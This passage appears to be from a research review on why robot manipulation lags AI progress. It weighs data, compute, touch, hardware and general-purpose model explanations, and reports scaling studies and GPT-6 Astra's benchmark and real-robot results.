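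Epoch AI itself drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that compute "doesn't seem to be the blocker". Robot companies have raised billions of dollars and could afford larger runs. They presumably hold back because training a bigger network on the same 10,000 hours mostly repeats recordings from the same kitchens. The small compute budgets would then result from the data shortage. They would still matter for takeoff speed, because once the recordings exist, compute would not force progress to be gradual.

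The 1% figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's newest entries date from July 2025, before most of the collections in the table above. Estimates of frontier training compute are also uncertain. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the company's training compute have typically been too high, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan was not talking about Grok 4, but if a frontier model needed 10²⁶ operations instead of 5 × 10²⁶, GR00T N1.5 would rise from 0.1% of the frontier to 0.6%, still a very large gap.

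Epoch AI's list also counts the computing power used to train a policy's pretrained parts. It therefore lists SayCan at 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, the same as PaLM, the language model inside it. By that count, a robot system in 2022 had about as much computing power behind it as any model in the world, but all of it went into choosing skills rather than moving the arm.

When GPT-6 Astra controls an arm, by contrast, its whole frontier training run informs the movements too. Astra's low score on XDOF's two-armed test roughly measures how much that training helps when the model has had little or no robot-specific training.

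### Missing touch and capable hands

Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that companies are collecting the wrong data, so more of it will not help. Robot companies hope to repeat the success of neural networks that learned to transcribe speech, label images and write text from huge numbers of examples, but in each case engineers had first worked out how to present the signal. Speech systems typically receive sound that software has split into frequency bands, a technique that grew out of research on which parts of a voice a telephone listener needs. Image networks receive pixels in a grid and treat a cat the same way wherever it appears in the picture. People had spent generations learning to record and transmit sound, pictures and writing, but nobody has built anything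 similar for touch.

Human hands rely heavily on touch. The hairless skin of the hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she dropped and fumbled matches and took about four times as long. A video of the first trial would show her hand movements but not the sensations that guided them. Brooks notes that the humanoid makers Figure and Tesla have bet on this kind of video, and he expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

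Robot hands are also weak. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* compares an average man, who can lift about 20 kilograms in each hand, with two well-known robot hands rated for 9 and 4 kilograms. Commercial hands have few touch sensors, with 17 on one and 94 on another. Electric motors perform poorly at small sizes, which makes strong, light fingers hard to build. Very capable AI could propose better materials and sensor layouts, but engineers would still have to test how well robot skin holds up over a month of hard use.

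Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that hardware is not the bottleneck, because machines under human control have done skilled work for decades. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote arms since the late 1940s, and they have also used machines to build structures under the sea and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers on a cable. Binder also argues that much of today's work needs dexterity only because people designed it for hands, and that a factory without people could bolt the tool straight to the robot's arm. Binder assumes AI that can do every job a person can do remotely, at a competitive cost. A reader commenting on the *Inference Magazine* essay similarly argues that people learn to pilot an unfamiliar robot in hours,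 so an AI that could not would hardly count as superintelligent.

Brooks and Binder are partly answering different questions. Remote operation shows what an arm can do under a competent controller. RoboDojo's human operators never failed with the real arms, which is good evidence of what the arms can do, at least on the tasks its designers chose. But the operators had a lifetime of experience touching things, and could guess from a picture how hard a gripper was squeezing. Brooks claims that a network without that experience cannot acquire it from video. In the match experiment, the woman did light the match with numb fingertips, but she could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense force through her muscles. Split-hook wearers also get some feedback, through the pull of the cable on the shoulder. Touch may affect how fast and reliably a robot does a job more than whether it can do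 the job at all.

Brooks had pointed to 15 chores that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out, which his colleague Benjie Holson had proposed as a humanoid Olympics. Physical Intelligence later tried a set of Holson's tasks with π0.6, a VLA that works from camera images without touch sensing. It succeeded in 52% of trials on average, after under nine hours of data collection for most tasks, which is better than Brooks's essay would lead anyone to expect from cameras alone. Physical Intelligence also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model on the same tasks without π0.6's earlier robot training, and it succeeded at none of them. So for these chores, missing robot experience was a larger obstacle than missing touch. A 52% success rate is still consistent with policies needing touch to do the chores reliably.

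People have also started to record touch. Brooks himself describes an MIT device that attaches a sensor-covered robot hand to a glove, so that the wearer's movements and the robot's touch signals are recorded together. 虎嗅网 mentions a 3,000-hour touch dataset, and the practitioners it cites say the bottleneck is the sensors, since the models can already use whatever data the sensors supply. If they and Brooks are right, robots will get better at contact-rich work at the pace of hardware development, and no software release will produce a sudden jump. If Binder is right, simple grippers are enough, and the jump will come once the controller is good enough.

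### Weak coupling to the best general-purpose models

In *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (Foundation for American Innovation, August 2026), Amelia Michael observed that most companies building robot policies use a small, old vision-language model to parse instructions and identify objects. Once such a model can tell a cup from a bowl, a more capable one adds little, and the robot-specific part still has to learn from the company's own recordings. Progress elsewhere in AI therefore improves robots only slightly. One of the few exceptions she knew of was Waddle Labs, a start-up that has language-model agents write control code or call smaller vision-language-action models.

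Michael thinks this could change abruptly. Above some threshold of ability, a general-purpose model might get round the slow accumulation of robot data in four ways:

- It could control robots itself, most likely by making the decisions and calling smaller policies for moment-to-moment motion.
- It could build simulations accurate enough to train policies that then work on real machines.
- It could work out from existing video what the hands in it were doing, and so turn the video into training data.
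- It could invent better architectures, training methods or ways of generating data.

None of these would necessarily require much new physical data. A robot company could in principle take a new model on the day of its release, use it to build a realistic simulator, and train a far better policy soon after. A forecaster who fitted a curve of robot skill against hours of recordings would miss the improvement, because the curve would describe a method the company had just abandoned.

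The video route shows how large such a jump could be. Goldberg puts YouTube at about 35,000 years of footage, roughly 300 times Nvidia's million hours. Only some of it shows hands at work, but a model that could read precise finger and object motions from ordinary video would close much of the data gap in the time it took to process the files. Goldberg doubts this will happen in the foreseeable future. Recovering exact three-dimensional motion from a flat image remains unsolved in computer vision, and current estimates are too noisy for robots to learn from reliably.

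Simulation has a similar difficulty. It already works well for walking, flying and backflips, but manipulation depends on friction and on tiny deformations where surfaces meet. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. The main question is whether a very capable model could infer the friction and deformations from existing recordings or whether someone has to measure them. *Inference Magazine* leans towards the view that measurement is needed, and adds that researchers need robots to test a better robot-training method but can test a better coding model entirely on a computer.

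Michael grants much of this. Skilled robots may need data that only slow, tedious collection can supply, which she calls "a very real possibility". Coding agents were already very useful in neighbouring fields but had not dramatically sped up robotics, which she counts as possible evidence for the pessimists. She also accepts that ordinary scaling of VLAs might reach human-level skill first, in which case help from general-purpose models would hardly matter.

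Direct control has advanced the most since she wrote. In August she said that new model releases had no dramatic effect on robotics, but three months later general-purpose models led Playground's ranking. The leap from GPT-5.5 to Astra through the same interface looks like the kind of threshold she described. It is also hard to explain if the lag comes only from a data shortage, unless OpenAI had already tuned Astra for robots, as Playground suspects AI companies generally do. These models pause between movements, so they have got around the data shortage only for tasks that tolerate delays.

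The explanations can all be true of different tasks. Folding a towel takes little touch and tolerates errors of a centimetre or more, while seating a plug takes a good deal of touch and tolerates almost none. They differ in what they predict for manipulation as a whole:

| Explanation | Predicted path | What could cause a jump | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data (Goldberg) | Steady gains as recordings accumulate, probably over more than ten years | A way to learn from video or cheap human recordings in place of robot data | Large gains from a model with no new robot data |
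| Little compute (the optimistic reading of Epoch AI's figures) | Modest gains, then a leap when a company trains a policy with 10 to 100 times more compute | One very large training run, if there is enough varied data to feed it | Larger runs that bring little improvement |
| Missing touch and hands (Brooks) | Delay on contact-rich tasks until sensors and hands improve | Better hardware; no software release would be enough | A camera-only policy that inserts plugs as fast and reliably as a person |
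| Missing control, with simple hardware sufficient (Binder) | Rapid gains once AI can do remote work in general | A controller as competent as a human operator | AI that does all remote work but fails with arms that people operate well |
| Weak coupling to general-purpose models (Michael) | Little response to new models, then a break in the trend | A general-purpose model above some threshold of ability | Successive stronger models that leave robot success rates unchanged |

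## Scaling experiments with robot data and model size

If robots lag because companies have too few recordings, training on more of them should raise success rates, while if the vision-language models inside the robots are too small, larger ones should help. Researchers test such claims with *scaling experiments*, in which they train one design several times, changing only the hours of data or the number of parameters, and plot the results. Language-model developers used curves like these to predict the results of larger training runs before paying for them. Robotics has few comparable studies. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026), a review of the field, points out that each real-robot success rate rests on tens or hundreds of trials, so any curve fitted to a handful of these rates is imprecise.

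Most of the studies report prediction error and success rate. Prediction error is the average gap between the movements a policy proposes and those a person made in recordings held out of training, so researchers can calculate it without a robot. Success rate requires trials on a real or simulated robot.

### More hours of recordings

Xiaomi has over 100,000 hours of handheld-gripper data, but the controlled runs in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* used only about 20,000 because the team did not have enough compute for more. The team pre-trained a vision-language-action model of about 5 billion parameters on 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% of that subset, then gave each version the same further training on robot recordings. It tested them on four chores from that further training (storing shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa), but in places and with objects that the recordings did not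 include.

Without any gripper data, the policy succeeded in 26% of trials. With 2,500 hours it reached 53%, with 10,000 hours 69%, and with 20,000 hours 75%. Success at storing shoes rose from 0% to 75%. In the two smallest runs, prediction error fell and then rose during training, a sign that the network had begun to memorise its recordings. This did not happen in the larger runs, so the smaller ones were probably limited by data.

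Xiaomi sees "no signs of saturation" in these figures, but the last doubling added only six points. Even with 100 trials per version, chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one comparison in three. Xiaomi did not repeat this test with the other 80,000 hours, so the experiment does not measure their effect.

The model trained on all 100,000 hours also learned four dexterous tasks that were missing from Xiaomi's robot data: packing a phone, refilling a printer, loading laundry and packing a box. With an average of under ten hours of demonstrations per task, it succeeded in 75% of trials, compared with 40% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5. Four times as many demonstrations raised the two scores to 85% and 53%. Each task had only ten trials, and success at printer refilling fell from 70% to 60% with more data. The two models differ in design, so the gap between them can't be attributed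 entirely to the hours of gripper data. On RoboDojo's simulated tasks, Xiaomi's model reached 13.9%, compared with 8.8% for the previous best policy.

In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with teleoperation data, which costs more to collect but records the robot itself. They trained their model, LingBot-VLA, on 3,000 to 20,000 hours of data from nine kinds of two-armed robot. Success rose throughout that range without levelling off, and the trend was similar on three different robots. The scaling test used 25 tasks they had picked from a set of 100. On the full set, after 130 demonstrations of each task, success rates were still low, at 16.9% for the finished model and 13.0% for π0.5.

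The largest claim comes from Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, which the company published in November 2025. GEN-0 had 270,000 hours of manipulation data, and the company was adding over 10,000 hours a week. It reported that prediction error on a new task follows a power law,

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D is the number of recorded movement sequences in pre-training and D_c and α are constants fitted to the results. Under this formula, ten times more data always multiplies the error by the same factor, 10^(−α). Generalist uses the formula to predict how well a model would handle clothes after a billion sequences. But it gave no value for α, so outsiders can't make the same prediction. The company also ran blind comparisons on real robots and found higher success with more pre-training, up to 99% in certain cases. Those best results came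 with over 550 hours of recordings for the tasks in question, which most buyers of a robot would not have.

### Larger models

Xiaomi also trained models with 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters on the same 20,000 hours. Prediction error fell as the model grew, but by less than it fell with more data, and the team concluded that data was the main bottleneck. The robot trials support this less clearly. Success rose from 61% to 75% to 79% as the model grew, a gain of 18 points over two doublings, compared with 22 points over three doublings of data. The last doubling of model size added only four points, and the last doubling of data added only six.

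Generalist AI found that a robot model may need to pass a certain size to keep benefiting from more data. Its 1-billion-parameter model stopped improving early in pre-training, while its 6- and 7-billion-parameter models kept learning. A lab that tested only small models would have wrongly concluded that more recordings had stopped helping.

In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) scaled the backbone much further, to 552 billion parameters, using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They froze each backbone and attached an identical new action network, so only that network learned from the robot demonstrations. The table gives success rates in percent, except in the last row.

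| Test | 2-billion backbones | 8- to 32-billion | 552-billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (familiar simulated tasks) | 91 | 94 | 96 |
| LIBERO-PRO (the same, with altered objects and scenes) | 23–29 | 23–31 | 45 |
| RoboCasa (unfamiliar simulated kitchens), 100 demonstrations per task | 43–45 | 43–46 | 55 |
| DexJoCo (simulated two-handed tasks), fully randomised | 21–22 | 21–22 | 24 |
| LIBERO's Goal tasks, 5 demonstrations each | 39 | 61 | 77 |
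| LIBERO's Goal tasks, 50 demonstrations each | 86 | 89–95 | 95 |
| Plugging in a charger, real robot | 4 of 10 | not tested | 9 of 10 |

The 552-billion-parameter DeepSeek backbone helped most when demonstrations were scarce or the scene had changed. With 50 demonstrations per task, its lead over the 32-billion model disappeared. Going from 2 to 32 billion parameters barely improved results on altered scenes, kitchens or two-handed work, so the gain at 552 billion may not come from size itself. The DeepSeek model is also newer, and it took in more than twice as many tokens per observation. Yu and colleagues did not separate these effects from the effect of size.

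They also tested π0.5's backbone, a small model that Physical Intelligence had already trained on a great deal of robot data. With the same new action network, it plugged in the charger in 8 of 10 trials. When the charger or the socket was in an unfamiliar position, it succeeded in 7 of 15 trials, compared with 8 for the very large model. On this task, a small model with robot experience did nearly as well as a very large one with general knowledge.

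The findings on size from Xiaomi and Yu's team are compatible because the two groups scaled different things. Xiaomi trained the whole network on thousands of hours of movement, so extra parameters gave it more room to store what it learned. In the ScaleVLA experiments, extra parameters could contribute only what the backbone had learned before robot training, and that knowledge made up for missing demonstrations. Amelia Michael argues that a better vision-language model adds little once it can tell a cup from a bowl. Her argument fits the results up to 32 billion parameters but not the jump in performance at 552 billion. But the large policy needs four data-centre processors and takes 216 milliseconds per action chunk, roughly twice as long as the small ones.

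### Whether human video can replace robot data

Handheld grippers are cheaper than robots, and head-mounted cameras, which record what researchers call *egocentric video*, are cheaper still. Software estimates where the hands are in each frame, and the policy learns to predict their next movements. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), an Nvidia-led study, trained a VLA on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of this video. Prediction error fell almost perfectly linearly with the logarithm of the hours, so each tenfold increase removed the same amount of error. *Motus2* (2026) found the same pattern with two-lens video, from 2,000 to 20,000 hours.

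Zheng and colleagues then moved the policies to a robot whose hands have 22 joints. They reported that average task completion rose steadily with the hours of human video, from only 0.30 out of 1 at 1,000 hours. Their full method also used four hours of robot recordings, matched to 50 hours of people doing the same tasks, and up to 100 robot demonstrations of each final task. It raised average success by 54% over a policy without pre-training. Human video therefore greatly reduced the need for robot data but did not remove it.

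Both straight lines measure how well a model predicts human hand movements. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether human video also improves predictions of robot movements. It kept robot data fixed at about 350 hours and varied the human video from 1% to 100% of roughly 1,850 hours. On recordings from a real two-handed robot, the hundredfold increase in human video cut the error in predicted wrist position by 20% for a VLA and 19% for a world action model. Predictions of wrist rotation and finger positions did not consistently improve.

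Success in simulated kitchens rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for the VLA and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the world action model. With 240 trials per policy, either gain alone could be due to chance, though the two together are more convincing. Yuan and colleagues suspect that errors in the estimated hand positions mask small finger movements. They add that human and robot fingers need different adjustments once they touch something. This fits Rodney Brooks's view that video leaves out much of what hands do. A VLA with an 8-billion-parameter backbone gained no more from the video than one with 4 billion.

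The variety of the data mattered more than the amount. When Yuan and colleagues replaced a mixture of sources with a similar number of hours from a single dataset, wrist error was 2.8 to 5.7 times as high.

*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) covers the widest range, from 100 to 50,000 hours of human video. Success stayed between 87% and 89% on familiar scenes, but rose from 49% to 73% on unfamiliar ones and from 21.5% to 43% on a harder randomised test. Human video seems to help a policy cope with places it has not seen, but to add little on tasks it already has demonstrations for. Lin and colleagues had found much the same for other data sources in their tests of mixed training data.

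In *RynnVLA-Latent*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid estimating hand positions. Their system compares two video frames and produces a compact code for what moved, whether the video shows a person, a robot or a simulation. The policy learns to predict these codes and switches to real robot commands only in the last stage of training. The dataset totals 30,100 hours, about 40% of it video of people. They trained on increasing shares of the data, starting with a tenth, and got the best results in simulation with all of it, though the larger model did slightly worse with 30% of the data than with 10%. They say their results do not establish a general scaling law.

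Another comparison in the same paper gives less reason to expect large gains from more data. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 84.7% on a simulated robustness test after training on all 30,100 hours of video, while a version trained on only about 1,000 hours scored 84.2%. The two runs also used different mixes of sources, but a gain of half a percentage point is far too small to justify the cost of thirty times more video. On six real-robot tasks, the full model averaged 60%, against 50% for π0.5, after training on demonstrations from those robots.

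Adding human video to robot data can hurt. *UniWAM* (2026) trained on 250 to 5,000 hours of robot recordings, with and without an equal amount of human video. At the small end of that range, differences between the human and robot footage hindered learning, and the human footage appeared to help only at the large end. However, Yuan and colleagues cite a 2026 study, HumanScale, in which curated human demonstrations worked better for pre-training than an equal amount of robot data.

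On balance, human video can replace much of the robot data that teaches a policy about new rooms, new objects and large arm movements. The evidence that it can do the same for finger control is weak, and all of these studies still used robot recordings at the end.

### Lower error and higher success

The charger test shows how prediction error can mislead. The policies with the 2-billion-parameter and 552-billion-parameter backbones had similar errors on the held-back recordings, yet one plugged in the charger four times out of ten and the other nine times. All three policies in the test picked up the charger and passed it between hands without trouble, and every failure from a familiar starting position happened at the socket.

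Prediction error is averaged over the whole recording, most of which shows the arms moving through empty air, where a centimetre either way is harmless. If the insertion takes up 5% of a recording, a policy that halved its error only there would improve its average by about 2.5%, which is easy to miss, although it might succeed twice as often. The average also includes as errors equally good movements that differ from the recorded ones, and it doesn't measure how a robot's own mistakes add up.

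Still, Zheng and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues and *UniWAM* all found that success on the robot or in simulation rose as prediction error fell. Those experiments varied only the data, whereas the charger test changed the backbone. In Xiaomi's size experiment, small differences in error accompanied an 18-point difference in success. Prediction error therefore looks like a fair guide to how more data affects a single design but a poor one for comparing designs. The review quoted above concluded that researchers have not yet established a dependable link.

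### What ten times more data would buy

Generalist published no exponent, but the other studies report enough numbers to estimate one. In the EgoStudy experiments, error fell by between 10% and 20% over a hundredfold increase in human video, depending on the model and the robot. That corresponds to a power law with an exponent of 0.02 to 0.05, so ten times more video would cut the error by 5% to 11%.

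Success rates are more useful. The table divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases it took.

| Study | Data | Change in success | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, real robots in unfamiliar places | Gripper data, 2,500 to 20,000 hours | 53% to 75% | 24 |
| *Open-HumanWAM*, unfamiliar scenes | Human video, 5,000 to 50,000 hours | 62.4% to 73.2% | 11 |
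| *Open-HumanWAM*, randomised test | Human video, 5,000 to 50,000 hours | 32.2% to 42.9% | 11 |
| Yuan and colleagues, simulated kitchens | Human video, 18 to 1,850 hours | 38.3% to 43.8% (VLA) | 3 |

The figure of 24 points for gripper data cannot simply continue, since Xiaomi's policy has only 25 points left to gain. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) offers a better form. In three manipulation tasks, the *failure* rate fell as a power of the number of demonstrations. Xiaomi's results fit that shape well, with an exponent of about 0.3:

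failure rate ≈ 25% × (20,000 / hours)^0.3

This gives failure rates of 47% at 2,500 hours and 31% at 10,000, as Xiaomi observed. Because 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5, ten times as much data would halve the failure rate. At 200,000 hours the policy would succeed in about 87% of trials on these chores. Reaching 95% would take about 4 million hours, and reaching 99% about 900 million, or 450,000 people recording full-time for a year. Noise in the trials could easily hide an exponent of 0.4, which would reduce the data needed for 99% to about 60 million hours.

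Two findings suggest that even this may be optimistic for difficult work or unreliable for long extrapolations. *The Curse of Precision* also found that the logarithm of the data needed rises in proportion to 1/(P − c), where P is the tolerance the task allows and c is a constant for each task. Assuming for simplicity that c is zero, if tightening the tolerance from 4 to 2 millimetres multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by 10, tightening it from 2 to 1 multiplies it by another 100. Inserting plugs and screws would then need far more data than moving sofas.

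*RoboJEPA* (2026) trained networks of up to 8 billion parameters to predict what a robot will sense after it moves. It fitted curves to the results from the smaller networks and tested them on the two largest. A power law with a constant exponent had roughly two to three times the error of one whose exponent changes with scale. Those predictions extrapolated only fourfold in model size, whereas going from 20,000 to 900 million hours is a 45,000-fold increase.

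### Steady progress or a jump

On their own, the data curves imply steady progress. None shows a sudden jump in success, and each further gain requires several times more data than the one before. The pace depends on how fast companies collect recordings. The largest collections have lately grown about tenfold a year, and at that rate failures would halve every year under Xiaomi's formula. But at a constant 10,000 hours a week, Generalist would need almost nine years to grow its collection from half a million hours to five million.

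Steady progress on single steps can look sudden to someone who watches whole jobs. Suppose a robot must get all ten steps of a job right. If it fails 20% of the time at each step, it finishes the job 0.8¹⁰ = 11% of the time. If each tenfold increase in data halves the failure rate per step, three such increases raise the share of finished jobs to 35%, then 60%, then 78%. The robot would go from useless for the job to fairly dependable.

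New abilities may also appear without anyone training for them. In August 2026, Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported that a model could copy a task after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. It succeeded in 59% of trials across ten short, simple tasks, including opening jars and zips. Generalist compares this with GPT-3, which could learn language tasks from one example. However, the company had already seen the number of training steps needed for a new task fall gradually from hundreds to tens to one before it tried none. The model's prediction error had also been falling for eight months, partly because of changes to its architecture and training methods, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of data alone.

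A break in the trend would more likely come from something these curves leave out, and the best candidate so far is a much better backbone. Replacing the best smaller backbone with DeepSeek's raised success on altered scenes from 31% to 45% with no extra robot recordings. That is a larger gain than Open-HumanWAM made on unfamiliar scenes with ten times as much video. A robotics company could repeat the swap whenever a stronger open model appears, if it can afford the processors. But the gain on two-handed tasks was two points, and in the charger test a small backbone with robot experience came within one success of DeepSeek's.

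## Benchmark tests of general-purpose models controlling robots directly

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra outscored every specialised policy on the public leaderboard for RoboDojo's simulated tasks, choosing the robot's movements itself. This was the most abrupt improvement in robot performance so far, and it involved no new robot recordings. Epoch AI had expected general-purpose models to take on more of the reasoning, such as deciding where objects belong, while learned policies supplied the movements. The result is the clearest candidate for a catch-up jump, and several teams have since tested the model closely enough to show how far the new ability reaches.

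### Anthropic's results two months earlier

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) connected Anthropic's models and some rivals to a range of robot bodies, including a simulated humanoid and a real Unitree Go2, the four-legged robot from Anthropic's Project Fetch. The manipulation test used a simulated arm in kitchen scenes adapted from LIBERO, a widely used set of tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. After each movement, the model received images and readings from the gripper's force sensors and replied with seven numbers for the next movement. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of its attempts, and many models completed none.

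Newer models got further before failing. Claude Opus 4.6 reached, touched and grasped the right object far more often than Opus 4. Legged robots were harder, and no model ever got the humanoid up off the floor, even though the researchers paused the simulator while a model generated its next command. Without the pauses, the robot would have needed about 83 commands a second, but the models could issue only one every few seconds.

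Berman and colleagues also had the models supervise a VLA instead of moving the arm themselves. The VLA did worse with a supervisor than alone. In July, even the strongest models slightly lowered its average performance, though they helped on tasks that it could not do by itself.

### Astra on RoboDojo

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's results tables covered mathematics, coding and computer use but included no robot benchmark. The gains closest to robotics were on BenchCAD, which tests computer-aided design, and ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right spot on a screen. Astra scored 95.9% on BenchCAD and 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 83.3% and 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

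Zhang and colleagues then ran Astra on all 42 of RoboDojo's simulated tabletop tasks, with 50 trials each, or 2,100 in total. They used their pose interface, in which Astra chooses where the grippers go and the robot moves them there without a learned motor policy. Nobody fine-tuned Astra for the tests.

Astra succeeded in 22.48% of trials. The best of the 40 public policies, a specialised one called DM0.5, succeeded in 19.34%. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88% through the same interface, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-Flash scored 1.92% on a smaller set of trials. Zhang and colleagues did not test GPT-5.6 Sol, which came between GPT-5.5 and Astra, so the 25-fold rise from GPT-5.5 to Astra may have happened in two steps.

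RoboDojo's average gives equal weight to five groups of tasks, and Astra's results differ enormously between them. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Task group | What the tasks demand | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation (12 tasks) | Chores and sorting, half of the trials with altered rooms and tables | 30.5 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
| Precision (8) | Inserting, pouring and building with little room for error | 4.0 | 16.8 | 0.0 |
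| Long-horizon (8) | Many steps that depend on each other | 8.3 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
| Memory (6) | Using something the robot saw earlier | 38.7 | 47.4 | 1.7 |
| Open (8) | Goals that are missing from the training data | 31.0 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Average | | 22.5 | 19.3 | 0.9 |

For the Open group, Chen and colleagues chose goals that are not in RoboDojo's training data, although the data includes the skills needed to reach them. Astra's overall lead depends on this group. Averaged over the other four groups, DM0.5 would lead Astra 23.7% to 20.4%.

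The individual tasks show the same split. Astra pushed a T-shaped block into position in 60% of trials, while no specialised policy reached 1%. It arranged number blocks into the largest possible number in 60% of trials, against 4.7% for the best policy, and picked the right symbol to complete an equation in 40%, against zero. But it failed every trial of inserting tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did in 59% of trials, and it built a tower from blocks and boards in only 2%, against 79% for the best policy.

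Many failures happened after Astra had worked out what to do. In a task based on mahjong, the robot has to complete a set of four with its own tiles after an opponent's move. Astra correctly chose the tile that matched the opponent's in one trial, but it completed the task in none of 50 trials, while the best specialised policy completed it in 90%. In other tasks, Astra lifted an object to the wrong height, approached at a bad angle, knocked over a half-built tower while reaching for the next block, and missed an object moving along a conveyor belt.

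Astra could sometimes correct itself. Zhang and colleagues repeated eight scenes in which it had already picked up the right object, this time disturbing the setup. It succeeded in all eight with the camera images upside down, in four with the coordinate axes reversed, and in three with a random error averaging 10 centimetres added to every movement. In one of the trials with reversed axes, Astra wrote at its fifth step that it had confused forward and back, then changed course. However, its instructions included the reversed limits, which may have hinted at the change. Eight trials per condition are also too few to rank the disturbances.

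### Unequal inputs

For every task, Astra received the official instruction plus a description and a list of the scoring stages from RoboDojo's wiki. The specialised policies did not have this extra text, because Zhang and colleagues took their scores from the leaderboard as it stood on 10 September instead of rerunning them. They also could not rule out that Astra's training included material about the benchmark. Either advantage could account for a lead of only 3 points, but neither could plausibly account for the gap between Astra and GPT-5.5, which received the same descriptions.

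Other differences favoured the specialised policies. RoboDojo supplies demonstrations for training, but Astra had none. Astra also had no depth measurements, so it had to judge distances from colour images. The software kept only the two most recent sets of images, an obvious handicap on memory tasks.

Astra performed worse when given a demonstration. On 340 matched trials, it succeeded in 22.9% without one, 17.9% when shown images and gripper positions from a successful attempt in a different layout, and 12.9% when given a description of such an attempt. Astra may have copied positions that were right for the other layout, but this explanation is untested.

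### The second RoboDojo figure

Zhou and colleagues measured a 26.92% success rate for Astra on the same 42 tasks, using a framework they call GPT-GEAR and ten trials per task instead of 50. With these sample sizes, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two studies about once in 15 comparisons, so the higher figure is probably due to the setup.

The two setups differed in several ways:

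- Astra received demonstrations that combined video frames, written steps and the movements themselves.
- It received the position and optics of each camera, and had to estimate the distance to an object before acting.
- It could look up any earlier image, and could check with the simulator whether it had finished.
- It ran at high reasoning effort, where Zhang and colleagues had used medium.

Because of the demonstrations, 26.92% is not a zero-shot result. Access to earlier images seems to have mattered most on the memory tasks, where success rose from 39% to 57%, adding 3.6 points to the average. But on the 12 generalisation tasks, success fell from 31% to 19%, and the list doesn't explain why extra help would have hurt. One possible reason is that each of Zhou and colleagues' commands moved the arm at most about 10 centimetres by default, so long movements took several calls.

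Their tests on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes and instructions, help explain why demonstrations helped here and hurt in the other study. Without a demonstration, Astra succeeded in 64% of 50 trials. Its success rate was 46% when it saw only a demonstration's first and last frames, and 86% when it was given frames, written steps and movements together. The form of the demonstration evidently matters a great deal, although Zhang and colleagues included gripper positions with their images and still found that demonstrations lowered performance.

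A separate experiment tested how well Astra estimates distance. On four LIBERO-Plus tasks, it succeeded in 47.5% of trials with colour images alone, in 60% when it also received the camera positions, and in 67.5% with a true depth map of the scene. In three examples that Zhou and colleagues examined, its depth estimates were off by 2 to 4 centimetres on average. An error that size rarely matters when a gripper closes on a block or a bowl, but it is many times too large for inserting a key or a plug.

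Touch data also helped. On five tasks from a benchmark for robots with touch sensors, Astra succeeded in 14% of trials from images alone and in 50% when it also received the measured forces as text. Pictures of the sensor readings helped less. While inserting an HDMI plug, Astra interpreted rising force as a sign that something was blocking the plug and adjusted its approach. It presumably saw few or no such readings in training, so its ability to use them is some evidence against Rodney Brooks's view that a network must first learn from large amounts of touch data, though Astra still failed half the trials.

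### Tight geometry, fingers and real arms

Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-GeoMotion to test robots on tasks where the goal is obvious but the motion is awkward. Its 36 scenes include passing a long bar through a narrow opening, standing a book upright in a slot, and turning a mug so that its handle faces a given way. Astra succeeded in four scenes (11.1%), and in half when given demonstrations. In the narrow-opening task it gripped the bar easily but could not turn and move it at the same time, and the bar got stuck.

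Astra also had difficulty with fingered hands. On 24 simulated tasks with a humanoid's jointed hands, it succeeded in 19% of trials, compared with 60.5% for OpenWAM-α, a policy trained on robot data. But with ordinary grippers on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks, Astra scored 76%, the highest of the methods compared, followed by OpenWAM-α with about 67%.

On a real two-armed robot, Astra succeeded in 10 of 25 zero-shot trials. It put a block in a bowl in all five attempts, but failed all five times to pick up a mango that was too long for the gripper to hold lengthwise and had a peach lying beside it. With one demonstration of a similar task, its total rose to 20 successes. Some failures could have been dangerous, such as when the robot knocked over the shelf it was supposed to rearrange.

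Zhang and colleagues got worse results with real robots. They stopped their hardware tests after Astra repeatedly ordered unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. In the 33 trials they kept, across 12 tasks, Astra fully succeeded once, at stacking bowls. They consider this a selective sample that cannot establish a general success rate. The tests do show that Astra looks safer in a simulator, where collisions do no damage, than it is on real robots.

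### Adding a learned policy

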